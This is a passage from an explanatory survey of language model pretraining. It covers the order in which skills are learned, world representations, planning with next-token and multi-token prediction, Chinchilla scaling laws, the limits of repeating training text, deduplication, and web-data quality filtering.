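Skills also tend to appear in a consistent order across models. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested checkpoints from four model families on 91 small tasks. Some tasks had one step, such as turning "run" into "running", and others combined steps, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". A skill counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold. They then ranked the skills by when each model learned them. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order, and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and were trained on different corpora, one of them mostly code.

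The models first learned to copy and to work out simple references, such as who a pronoun refers to. They then learned to change between upper and lower case, then to change word forms, and then to translate and do other tasks that depend on knowledge. They learned multi-step arithmetic and the harder combinations of tasks last. In 54 of 76 comparisons, they learned a combined task no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 they learned it before one part, and in 3 before both. Those 3 all involved giving a word's first letter, so a combination that looks harder to a person isn't always harder for a model.

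The agreement depended on measuring all the models against the same accuracy. When Liu and colleagues instead used a fraction of each model's own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. They suggest that a weak model can reach most of its best score early without being able to do the task. They also ranked all the skills a model never learned as tied for last, which may have raised the correlations because many models then had the hardest tasks in last place.

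The researchers predicted a model's accuracy on a combined task over the course of training from one kind of information alone, how similar the model's internal representation of that task was to its representations of other tasks. These predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variance in accuracy on average, depending on the model. A developer could use this method to check whether a model is learning on schedule without testing every skill.

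### Does prediction produce a model of the world?

Some text is much easier to predict if you know the situation it describes. The legal moves in a board game depend on where the pieces are, and the next turn on a taxi route depends on the streets. A model might therefore learn to keep track of the board or the map, even if it is trained only on lists of moves or turns.

The best-known evidence for this comes from Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and flip their opponent's. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT, called Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without showing it the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts what is on each square from the model's internal numbers. The probe was right for nearly all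 the squares. This showed that the model's internal numbers contained information about the board, but not that the model used it, so the researchers edited those numbers to represent a different board. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no real game could have reached it, which showed that the model was using its representation of the board to choose moves.

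In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi rides through Manhattan, then reconstructed the street map that the models' predictions implied. The models chose legal turns almost every time, but the maps contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with six passes through the data instead of one. A standard transformer predicted a legal turn 100% of the time on ordinary routes, and 97% of its complete routes between new pairs of places were valid. When the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell to 85%. They also gave it two different routes to the same intersection, with the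 same destination. A model with a correct map should continue both in the same way, but this one did so only 65% of the time.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Their transformer predicted the paths of planets in simulated solar systems very accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. The formula that best fit its answers changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

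The same study also tested models on Othello, and the results help reconcile the two sides. Those models tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves, which is all a model needs to distinguish to predict the next move. The loss rewards a distinction only when it improves predictions on the training text, so a model can learn a useful part of the underlying system without learning all of it. A model that predicted every possible route perfectly would have to behave as if it had the correct map, but one that is nearly perfect on ordinary routes can still have large errors on streets and detours that rarely come up.

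Teoh and colleagues add a reason specific to transformers. At each new position, a transformer can look back at the original tokens and compute only what it needs next. Training therefore puts little pressure on it to build a complete summary of the past, which would contain everything needed to predict the rest of the text.

### A planning task that teacher forcing makes harder

Looking back can also let a model avoid planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrated this with a puzzle called the path-star graph. Several separate paths lead out from one starting point, and the model has to write down the path that ends at a given goal. Take two paths, 7 → 3 → 9 → 5 and 7 → 8 → 2 → 4. The model sees the connections in a random order, along with the start and the goal:

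2→4, 7→3, 9→5, 7→8, 3→9, 8→2; start 7, goal 4

The correct answer is 7, 8, 2, 4. There is an easy way to find it: start at the goal and work backward. Only 2 leads to 4, only 8 leads to 2, and only 7 leads to 8. But the model has to write the path forward, and under teacher forcing it always sees the correct earlier part of the answer:

| Next number | Answer so far | How the model can find it |
|---|---|---|
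| 8 | 7 | Work backward from the goal, 4 |
| 2 | 7, 8 | Find the connection that starts with 8 |
| 4 | 7, 8, 2 | Find the connection that starts with 2 |

Two of the three predictions need only a simple lookup, which the model learns quickly. Once those predictions are nearly perfect, their gradients are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing more from them. It can then learn only from the choice between 3 and 8, which requires chaining several backward steps. An error in any one step usually makes the answer wrong. With ten possible operations at each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations to search, and partial progress would hardly lower the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

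The researchers trained transformers and a Mamba model on 200,000 of these graphs. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same size and shape they chose the correct path no more often than chance. They were right about half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. To confirm the shortcut, the researchers made the models start with a randomly chosen first step. In most settings, the models then followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

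In the path-star task, the model never learns the right first step, so a program that checks and corrects each step would have no good prediction to work from. The accumulation of errors when a model writes its own text is a different problem. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one mistake, but such a program could still correct it.

Two changes show that the problem is the training, not the network. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the models write the path backward, from goal to start, even small models trained from scratch could learn the task. They also replaced the earlier part of the answer with a meaningless symbol during training, so the model couldn't use the lookup and had to work out every number from the graph. Finding the number just before the goal takes one backward step, finding the one before that takes two, and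 so on, which gives the model easier problems to learn from first. Hiding the earlier answer worked on some of the simpler graphs, but on most graphs the models couldn't fit even the training examples.

### Does the failure matter for ordinary text?

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected, but didn't test, that the same failure could happen with stories, where a writer may need to know the ending before choosing the opening. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the failure depends on details of the puzzle. In the original task, the goal is always at the end of a path. When Frydenlund made the goal a randomly chosen point on the path instead, small transformers could learn the task with ordinary next-token training. Some of these points are only one or two steps from the start, which gives the model easier problems that the original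 task lacks. Mixing graphs of different sizes also worked, as did training on branching trees and testing on simple paths. The lookup shortcut was still available in several of these versions, so it can't explain the failure on its own.

None of the changes worked well as the graphs grew larger, and the largest Frydenlund tried had only five paths. Choosing random points succeeded in just 3 of 20 runs with the original study's fixed set of training graphs and wider range of numbers. Even so, ordinary text is probably more like the easier versions, because it contains problems of many lengths and difficulties. A model can also avoid the problem by writing out intermediate steps before its answer. Frydenlund's models had no trouble when they learned to write the path backward and then forward.

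There is also some evidence that next-token training makes models look ahead on ordinary text. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) describes an experiment on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, in which a simple probe could predict two or three tokens ahead from the numbers in the model's middle layers. One would expect this if errors at later positions also adjust the calculations at earlier ones. But predicting the next few words doesn't show that a model has a plan for a whole story.

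### Predicting more than the next token

The most common change to the training task is multi-token prediction. At each position, one output layer predicts the next token, another predicts the one after that, and so on. In the simplest version, the loss is the average of the cross-entropy losses for these predictions. Once trained, the model can still write one token at a time using only the first output layer.

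Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested this on path-star graphs with two paths of five points. With 500,000 training examples, a model that predicted two tokens at a time solved every test graph. A model trained only on the next token stayed at 50%, however much data it had. They then used a graph that branches at every step, where looking up the previous number no longer gives the answer. Next-token training now improved with more data, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. On logic puzzles that require finding true-or-false values to satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% when the model predicted seven tokens ahead. On the number puzzle Countdown, it rose only from 60% to 65%.

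Their proof explains the advantage for a simplified transformer with two layers and a graph with two short paths. The correct answer lists the start, a middle point and the goal. When the model predicts the middle point, its extra output predicts the goal, which is already in the question. That output is computed directly from the first layer, so its gradient trains the first layer to find the goal regardless of what the second layer is doing. The second layer can then learn to find the point that leads to the goal. With next-token training alone, the two layers have to learn both steps together, and each step is of little use without the other. The researchers saw similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer trained on larger graphs, although the proof doesn't cover it.

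Multi-token prediction doesn't always work. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that a model with four outputs failed on graphs with five paths, while a model trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear solved every test graph. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept the loss the same and instead inserted information about later goals into the training sequences, which also helped on path-star graphs.

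Next-latent prediction, which Teoh and colleagues introduced in November 2025, trains a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. During training, a small extra network takes the final layer's representation at one position, along with the next token, and predicts the representation at the following position. Reducing the error in this prediction pushes the transformer to include in each representation the information needed to predict the next one. The researchers prove that if a model does both tasks perfectly, each representation contains all the information from the earlier text that helps predict the rest.

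They tested it on the original version of the path-star task, with 200,000 training graphs. It solved close to 100% of the graphs in all three sizes they tried, the largest with seven paths of seven points, while multi-token prediction did not. The street map also improved. The model gave the same continuation for two routes to the same intersection in 71% of cases instead of 65%. It also kept 95% of its routes valid despite random detours, as did multi-token prediction.

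The large gains on graph puzzles didn't carry over to general language tasks, at least in models with 1.3 billion parameters. Teoh and colleagues trained models of this size on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Next-latent prediction raised average accuracy on a set of standard benchmarks from 58.8% to 59.2%, and multi-token prediction left it almost unchanged. Both slightly worsened perplexity, from 10.5 with ordinary training to 10.9 and 11.0, possibly because the extra task uses some of the model's limited capacity.

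Multi-token prediction has nevertheless spread to large released models. Huang and colleagues and Wyatt and colleagues both cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, which learned to predict one extra token through an additional module. GLM-4.5 from Zhipu and Qwen3-Next from Alibaba, both released in 2025, have similar modules. One attraction is speed, because the model can draft the next few tokens with its extra predictions and then check them all in one pass, which is faster than producing them one by one. In Teoh and colleagues' tests, multi-token prediction made generation up to 1.75 times as fast, and next-latent prediction made it up to 3.3 times as fast.

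## How much text does a model need, and what happens when text is repeated?

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations (FLOP), so for a fixed amount of computation, doubling the size of the model halves the amount of text it can be trained on. An influential 2020 analysis by Kaplan and colleagues favoured large models trained on comparatively little text. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they had extrapolated from the early part of training runs, which biased the result towards size. GPT-3 and Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter.

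In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens each and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla using as much compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, where it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

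### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula, the best-known scaling law for language models:

loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

*E* is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text, so it estimates the entropy of the text. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from a limited amount of text. Researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to the losses of finished runs.

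The constants in the original paper were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of its charts and fitted the formula again. They got *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, the formula gives the following losses for three ways of spending Chinchilla's budget of about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP:

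| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Model term | Data term | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 1.25 | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 320 | 0.132 | 0.045 | 1.994 |

For a given budget, the loss is lowest when shifting a little between text and parameters no longer reduces it. Raising *N* by 1% shrinks the model term by about 0.35%, and the matching 1% cut in *D* raises the data term by about 0.37%. For Chinchilla these changes almost cancel. Because the two exponents are close, the best *N* and *D* grow at nearly the same rate, and a budget a hundred times larger should allow roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Returns diminish quickly, since halving the model term or the data term takes about seven times the parameters or the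 text, respectively.

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the 20 they had used for Chinchilla and found by two other methods. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the error to rounding in the published constants and to a fitting program that had stopped too early. The corrected fit gives about 20. The original margins of error were also too narrow, and would have required some 600,000 training runs to justify. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but the ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used.

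The individual constants are much less certain than the ratio. The standard error of *B* is more than half its value, and a different corpus or tokenizer gives different constants. The best ratio may also depend on the quality of the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which the best ratio had fewer tokens per parameter when the text was better.

### Why developers train for longer

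The 20-to-1 rule gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. That compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and it adds up because a popular model generates an enormous number of tokens. The 17.5-billion-parameter model in the table has a loss only 0.02 nats higher than Chinchilla's and takes about a quarter of the compute to run. Many developers accept that trade-off, and some go much further. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. That is 1,875 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version, nearly a hundred times the rule's ratio, and about ten times the ratio for the 70-billion-parameter version.

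As a result, corpora have grown even where models have not. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first Llama models, from 2023, were trained on about a trillion tokens and the Llama 4 models on up to 40 trillion. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent open model built mainly for Korean. Its corpus has 19.7 trillion tokens, of which 13 trillion are general English text, 3.7 trillion are mathematics and code, and only 1.1 trillion are general Korean text. The developers could not find enough good Korean text, and they used other models to generate 4.5 trillion tokens.

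### How much human text is there?

The most cited estimate of how much text is on the indexed web is by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, in *Will we run out of data?* (2024). They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, their median estimate was 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl's archives hold about 130 trillion tokens.

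Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues judged from earlier filtering experiments that developers could keep 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly harming the model. They then adjusted upwards because a model can train on the same text several times, which gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Paying people to write more would add little. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

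The largest corpora had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If that continued, a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, or in 2027 if developers exceeded the Chinchilla ratio fivefold. Llama 4's 40 trillion tokens are well short of 300 trillion, but several leading developers don't publish the size of their corpora, so outsiders can't tell how close the largest runs have come. The supply of text grows much more slowly than demand. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold.

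The estimate of 300 trillion tokens depends on how well repetition works. The Epoch researchers assume that repetition increases the effective stock two to five times, so their figure represents about 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text. If large models gain less from repeated text than the researchers assumed, the stock will run out sooner.

### Reading the same corpus several times

That assumption goes back to Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), who trained models for different numbers of epochs in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They found that up to about four epochs cost almost nothing compared with the same number of tokens of new text. After that, each further pass helped less. Their scaling law replaces *D* in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of text:

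effective tokens = *D* × [1 + *R* × (1 − e^(−*r* ÷ *R*))]

where *r* is the number of passes after the first and *R* sets a ceiling on what repetition can add. Suppose *R* is 15. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 epochs of new text, forty are worth 14.9, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16.

Kim and colleagues found that an extra pass can be harmful, although in this formula it is useless at worst. They wanted to know how good a model could get with a fixed corpus and no limit on compute, so they took 200 million tokens of web text and started with a 300-million-parameter model, thirty times larger than the Chinchilla rule suggests. With the usual training settings, validation loss fell for a number of epochs and then rose, because the model was fitting details of those particular documents. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem, since one with 1.4 billion parameters did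 worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of epochs for each size. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen overfitting, but they left most of those runs out when they fitted their formula.

The remedy was much stronger regularisation, meaning methods that discourage a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, the slight pull towards zero that AdamW applies to every parameter. At a learning rate of 0.001, the usual setting of 0.1 shrinks each parameter by 0.01% per step. A value that helps with only one passage tends to fade unless that passage keeps coming back, while gradients from many passages regularly reinforce a value that helps with them. The largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about thirty times the usual setting. With stronger weight decay, larger models again outperformed smaller ones, and the best number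 of epochs was 8 or 16, depending on size.

Kim and colleagues also trained several models that differed only in their starting parameters and the order of the text, then combined them into an ensemble by averaging their scores for each next token. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than they projected for any single model, however large. One explanation is that a single model tends to learn to use one of several useful clues in the text, and separately trained models learn to use different ones.

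| Method, with 200 million tokens of text | Estimated lowest loss (nats) | New text needed to match it with usual settings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best size and epochs | 3.75 | – |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size and number of models | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolations to models of infinite size. The gains Kim and colleagues measured were smaller but still large. Their best single model matched the result of training on 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched 3.75 times as much. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained on text generated by eight others kept 83% of the improvement. The method also helped an existing model learn mathematics. An ensemble of eight, further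 trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the usual settings.

### Newer work on masking and batch size

In June 2026, Xu, Wu and colleagues added a second form of regularisation in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. Their models trained on each passage twice, once as usual and once with random tokens in the context replaced by a special symbol. Hiding tokens makes it harder for the model to reproduce a memorised passage, so it has to rely more on patterns that also hold in other text. This lowered the loss at every model size, by 0.006 nats for the smallest and about 0.03 for the largest, and had about the same effect as training on 1.3 times as much text. The most striking benchmark result was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45% to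 55%, only five points above the 50% expected from guessing.

The idea came from diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage. Earlier studies had found that they did better than ordinary models when text was repeated. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with the usual weight decay: the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage came from training the ordinary model with too little weight decay.

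They also found that the Chinchilla formula fits badly when text is scarce. Because it adds separate terms for parameters and text, it predicts that going from 100 million to 400 million distinct tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In their experiments the large models gained more, which makes sense because a small model can't make full use of even the smaller corpus. Their replacement formula links the two quantities:

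loss = *E* + (*A* ÷ *N*^ρ + *B* ÷ *U*^(ρ ÷ (1 + α)))^(α ÷ ρ)

*U* is the number of distinct tokens, and ρ controls how sharply the main limit shifts from parameters to text. Both formulas were fitted to runs with up to 300 million tokens, then used to predict the losses for 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 nats for the new formula and 0.031 for Chinchilla's.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, October 2026) found that smaller batches can make repeated text more useful. Min trained three models, with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on a billion distinct tokens. Developers usually prefer large batches because many chips can then work on the same step, and public training recipes for models of this size use 512 to 2,048 sequences per batch. With repeated text, a batch of 64 was best for all three models. For the largest, cutting the batch from 512 to 64 lowered the loss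 from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the number of useful epochs from 8 to 20. A small batch gives a noisier estimate of the gradient, and the noise probably makes it harder for the model to fit the details of individual documents. Below 64, the additional steps led to more overfitting.

At the best batch size, weight decay mattered much less, and a setting of 0.3 worked from the first epoch to the last useful one. So very strong weight decay may help at least partly by making up for other settings that don't suit repeated text. Min found two other changes that helped. One was to join the documents into new sequences for every epoch, so that the model never saw the same sequence twice. The other was to apply weight decay to the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, using the same lists for input and output. Together they lowered the loss to 2.946 and made 32 epochs useful. For the smallest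 model, the best number of epochs rose to 240.

Small batches take time, however, because each step has to wait for the one before. Min estimated that training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion distinct tokens with this method would take 214 epochs and more than 22 years on about 6,000 chips. The estimate goes far beyond the sizes tested and is only an illustration, but it shows that an unlimited supply of chips would not be enough. When the deadline is short, large batches are better because they get through more text.

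### Do large models gain less from repetition?

When Kim and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Min trained models from scratch, they used at most 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion distinct tokens. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tried to measure how the value of repetition changes with scale. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion distinct tokens and estimated the ceiling *R* separately for each combination of model size and token count. *R* fell as models got larger and as the amount of text per parameter increased. Their fitted formula gives an *R* of about 4 for a 600-million-parameter model at the Chinchilla ratio, 2 for one with 3 billion parameters, and 0.6 for one with 70 billion. By these estimates, repeating the text endlessly would improve the 70-billion-parameter model less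 than one pass over an equal amount of new text.

The researchers conclude that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger or longer-trained models should use fewer epochs. Paraphrasing, another way to stretch a corpus, showed a similar decline and did little for large models in their projections. The figure for 70 billion parameters extrapolates more than a hundredfold in model size, so it is weak evidence about any real model.

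Min's results agree with those of Qin and colleagues on model size, since the smallest model could use several times as many epochs as the largest. The results seem to disagree on the amount of text, because Min found that more distinct text made later epochs useful. But Min recorded when further passes stopped lowering the loss, while Qin and colleagues compared each pass with new text. A tenth pass can still lower the loss a little while helping far less than new text would.

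### When only some passages repeat

Repeating a whole corpus four times repeats every document equally, but duplication on the web is uneven. A licence notice, news agency story or advertisement can occur on thousands of sites, while most pages occur once. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence occurs more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used corpus drawn from Common Crawl. When models trained on such corpora generated text without a prompt, more than 1% of it was copied word for word from the training data.

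Repetition can lead to copying because training raises the probability of each correct next token. If a passage always continues in the same way, every repetition pushes the probabilities of the same tokens towards 1. Small increases in these probabilities greatly raise the chance of reproducing a long passage exactly. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 has only a 0.5% chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens, but at 0.99 the chance is 61%. Copying can therefore become common quite suddenly as the number of repetitions grows.

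Lee and colleagues used two programs to remove duplicates. One searched for long strings of tokens that occurred more than once in the corpus. The other searched for near-identical documents, such as two pages made from one template, by comparing short fingerprints computed from the overlapping runs of words in each document. Documents that shared most of these runs had similar fingerprints. Models trained on the deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy. Most large open corpora now go through a similar process.

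Duplicates can also make a model worse at predicting new text. Hernandez and colleagues (2022) trained models on data in which 90% of the tokens were new and 10% came from a small set of repeated documents. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform like one with half as many. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repetitions. The researchers linked the damage to weaker induction heads, which copy patterns from the context.

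The models in that study all saw the same number of tokens regardless of size, so the large ones were undertrained. In June 2026, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, this time with training text in proportion to model size. They kept the repeated share of the text at 10% and varied only whether it consisted of many documents repeated a few times or a few documents repeated thousands of times, with a range of mixes in between. The held-out text contained none of the repeated documents. Again, the models did worst in the middle of the range. For a model with 344 million parameters, the most harmful choice was about 4.5 million tokens repeated roughly 155 times. For one with 34 million, it was about 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times.

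A likely reason is that the model quickly memorises a tiny set of documents, which then produces almost no gradient, while a large set repeated a few times is nearly as good as new text. In between, the set is large enough to take up much of the model's capacity and is repeated often enough for the model to memorise it. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in a simple statistical model with no neural network, so the peak doesn't seem to depend on how transformers work.

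In each set of runs, the worst case raised the loss by only 1% to 4%. But loss falls so slowly with compute that making up even a small increase takes a lot more compute. The 344-million-parameter model ended up no better than one trained without repetition on 67% of the compute, though the exact figure is uncertain because the comparison curve is based on six runs. Leaving out the repeated tenth would have saved 10% of the compute and probably given a better model. The researchers warn against applying their formula for the worst number of repetitions to very large models, and with good reason, since at 70 billion parameters it gives less than one.

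Deduplication programs compare wording, so they miss documents that say the same thing in different words. Kazdan and colleagues tested whether such documents act as duplicates in training by comparing the gradient from a document with the gradient from its translation. In weak models, the two gradients were no more alike than those of unrelated English documents. In more capable models, they pointed in clearly similar directions, so training on the translation partly repeated the effect of training on the original.

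A larger corpus also contains more documents with close matches. In an already deduplicated set of 190 million educational web pages, the number of close matches grew much faster beyond about 10 million documents than in smaller samples. To estimate the effect on training, Kazdan and colleagues trained models on documents drawn at random, with repeats, from pools of limited size. Exact repeats are a pessimistic substitute for close matches, because they are more redundant than paraphrases. With a small pool, the smallest models followed the normal scaling curve, but larger models fell increasingly far behind it. A developer who tests a corpus on small models could therefore miss a shortage of distinct text that only shows up in the full-size run.

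## What counts as good training text, and how is it chosen?

Developers discard most of the web text they collect and try to keep the highest-quality part. Quality can mean that a page is fluent, true or educational, or that text like it raises a model's benchmark scores. A page about a miracle cure can be fluent but false, and a page of football results can be accurate but teach very little.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) shows that filters can keep text that is fluent but incorrect. Some people run programs that feed useless material to the crawlers that collect web text. Nepenthes traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages, and Poison Fountain supplies defective computer code. The researchers ran the output of both through copies of public filtering pipelines. One pipeline kept only 3% of the maze pages. Another kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, although 66.5% of the samples they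 audited had defects. These filters judge text by how it looks, and broken code can look just like working code.

Developers usually choose training text by its effect on benchmark scores. Nobody can check trillions of tokens for truth, but a team can train two small models that differ only in their training text and see which scores higher. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues describe training more than 70 models this way to build FineWeb, an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens. They counted text as good if it helped a model with 1.71 billion parameters answer benchmark questions, which were mostly multiple-choice and about common sense and school subjects. They chose these benchmarks because even a small model improves steadily on them.

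### One page through the pipeline

A web page might contain an amateur astronomer's 600-word explanation of the phases of the Moon, surrounded by a menu, a cookie notice, advertisements and readers' comments.

The first step is to extract the explanation from the HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display the page. Common Crawl provides a plain-text version, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too many menus and other clutter. Their models improved when they used an extraction program called trafilatura instead. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced another open corpus called DCLM, reports the same pattern, with average benchmark scores of 24.5 for models trained on trafilatura's text and 20.7 for those trained on Common Crawl's. Tables and code are harder to extract than prose. If the astronomer's page has a table of moonrise times, one program may keep it intact and another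 may scramble it. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of program changed scores by up to 10 percentage points on a test about tables and 3 points on a programming test.

Next, a small classifier estimates which language the page is in. FineWeb keeps pages that score at least 0.65 for English. Simple rules then count the words, measure repetition and look for stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". These rules help filter out lists of search keywords, which contain few stop words, and spam, which often repeats the same lines. The Moon page should pass all of these checks.

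Some rules are cruder. C4 excludes every page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets usually come from computer code, but this excludes programming tutorials too. It also drops every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark, which would delete the astronomer's headings. When Penedo and colleagues tested the C4 rules one at a time, the punctuation rule raised scores on one benchmark the most, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. All the other rules together did better than the punctuation rule alone and removed only about 7%, so FineWeb uses those.

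If other sites have copied the Moon page, the pipeline should keep one copy, because duplicates waste compute and encourage memorisation. FineWeb finds near-copies with a method called MinHash. The program lists every run of five words in a document, converts each run into a number with a fixed formula, and records the smallest number. Two documents have the same smallest number with a probability equal to their similarity *s*, the share of their distinct five-word runs that occur in both. The program repeats this with 112 formulas, in 14 groups of 8, and treats two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers in any group agree:

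P(match) = 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

Two documents that are 50% similar have a 5% chance of matching. The chance rises to 77% at 75% similarity and to above 99.9% at 90% similarity.

FineWeb draws on 96 Common Crawl archives. Removing duplicates across all of them left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on these were little better than models trained on the text with its duplicates. Penedo and colleagues then examined one archive from 2013 and found that a model trained on the text that had survived did worse than one trained on the text they had removed. The surviving text had more advertisements and keyword lists, probably because good pages stay online for years, so the program had found them again in later archives and deleted them from this one. Removing duplicates within each archive separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave better models. Exact copies are a simpler case, and a more recent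 pipeline, *CuraWeb* (2026), removes them across twelve years of archives, which reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

A classifier then scores the page for quality, and in most recent pipelines, filtering by this score removes more text than any other step. Finally, the developers remove benchmark questions and answers. Marin, an open project that trains language models, deletes any document that shares a run of 13 words with a benchmark (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). If the astronomer had copied a long question from a benchmark science test, Marin would delete the page. This step removed 13.66 billion of Marin's 25.25 trillion tokens, or about 0.05%. It would miss a reworded question, because the match has to be exact.

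The DCLM team tested whether leaked questions had raised their model's MMLU score by removing passages from their corpus that matched MMLU questions and training the model again. The retrained model scored 52.7%, compared with 51.8% before, so the leaked questions don't explain the model's performance.

### Two ways to train a quality classifier

The amount of text left after each stage of FineWeb shows how much the classifier removes. The last row is FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus.

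| Stage | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Extraction, language and repetition rules | 36 trillion |
| Deduplication within each archive | 20 trillion |
| Rules from C4 and a few new ones | 15 trillion |
| Educational score of 3 or more | 1.3 trillion |

DCLM's classifier uses fastText, a very simple program. It represents each word as a short list of numbers, averages the lists over the whole page, and turns the average into a score between 0 and 1. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were positive examples, and the other half were a random sample of web pages. They then scored the whole corpus and kept the top 10%. The choice of positive examples made a large difference:

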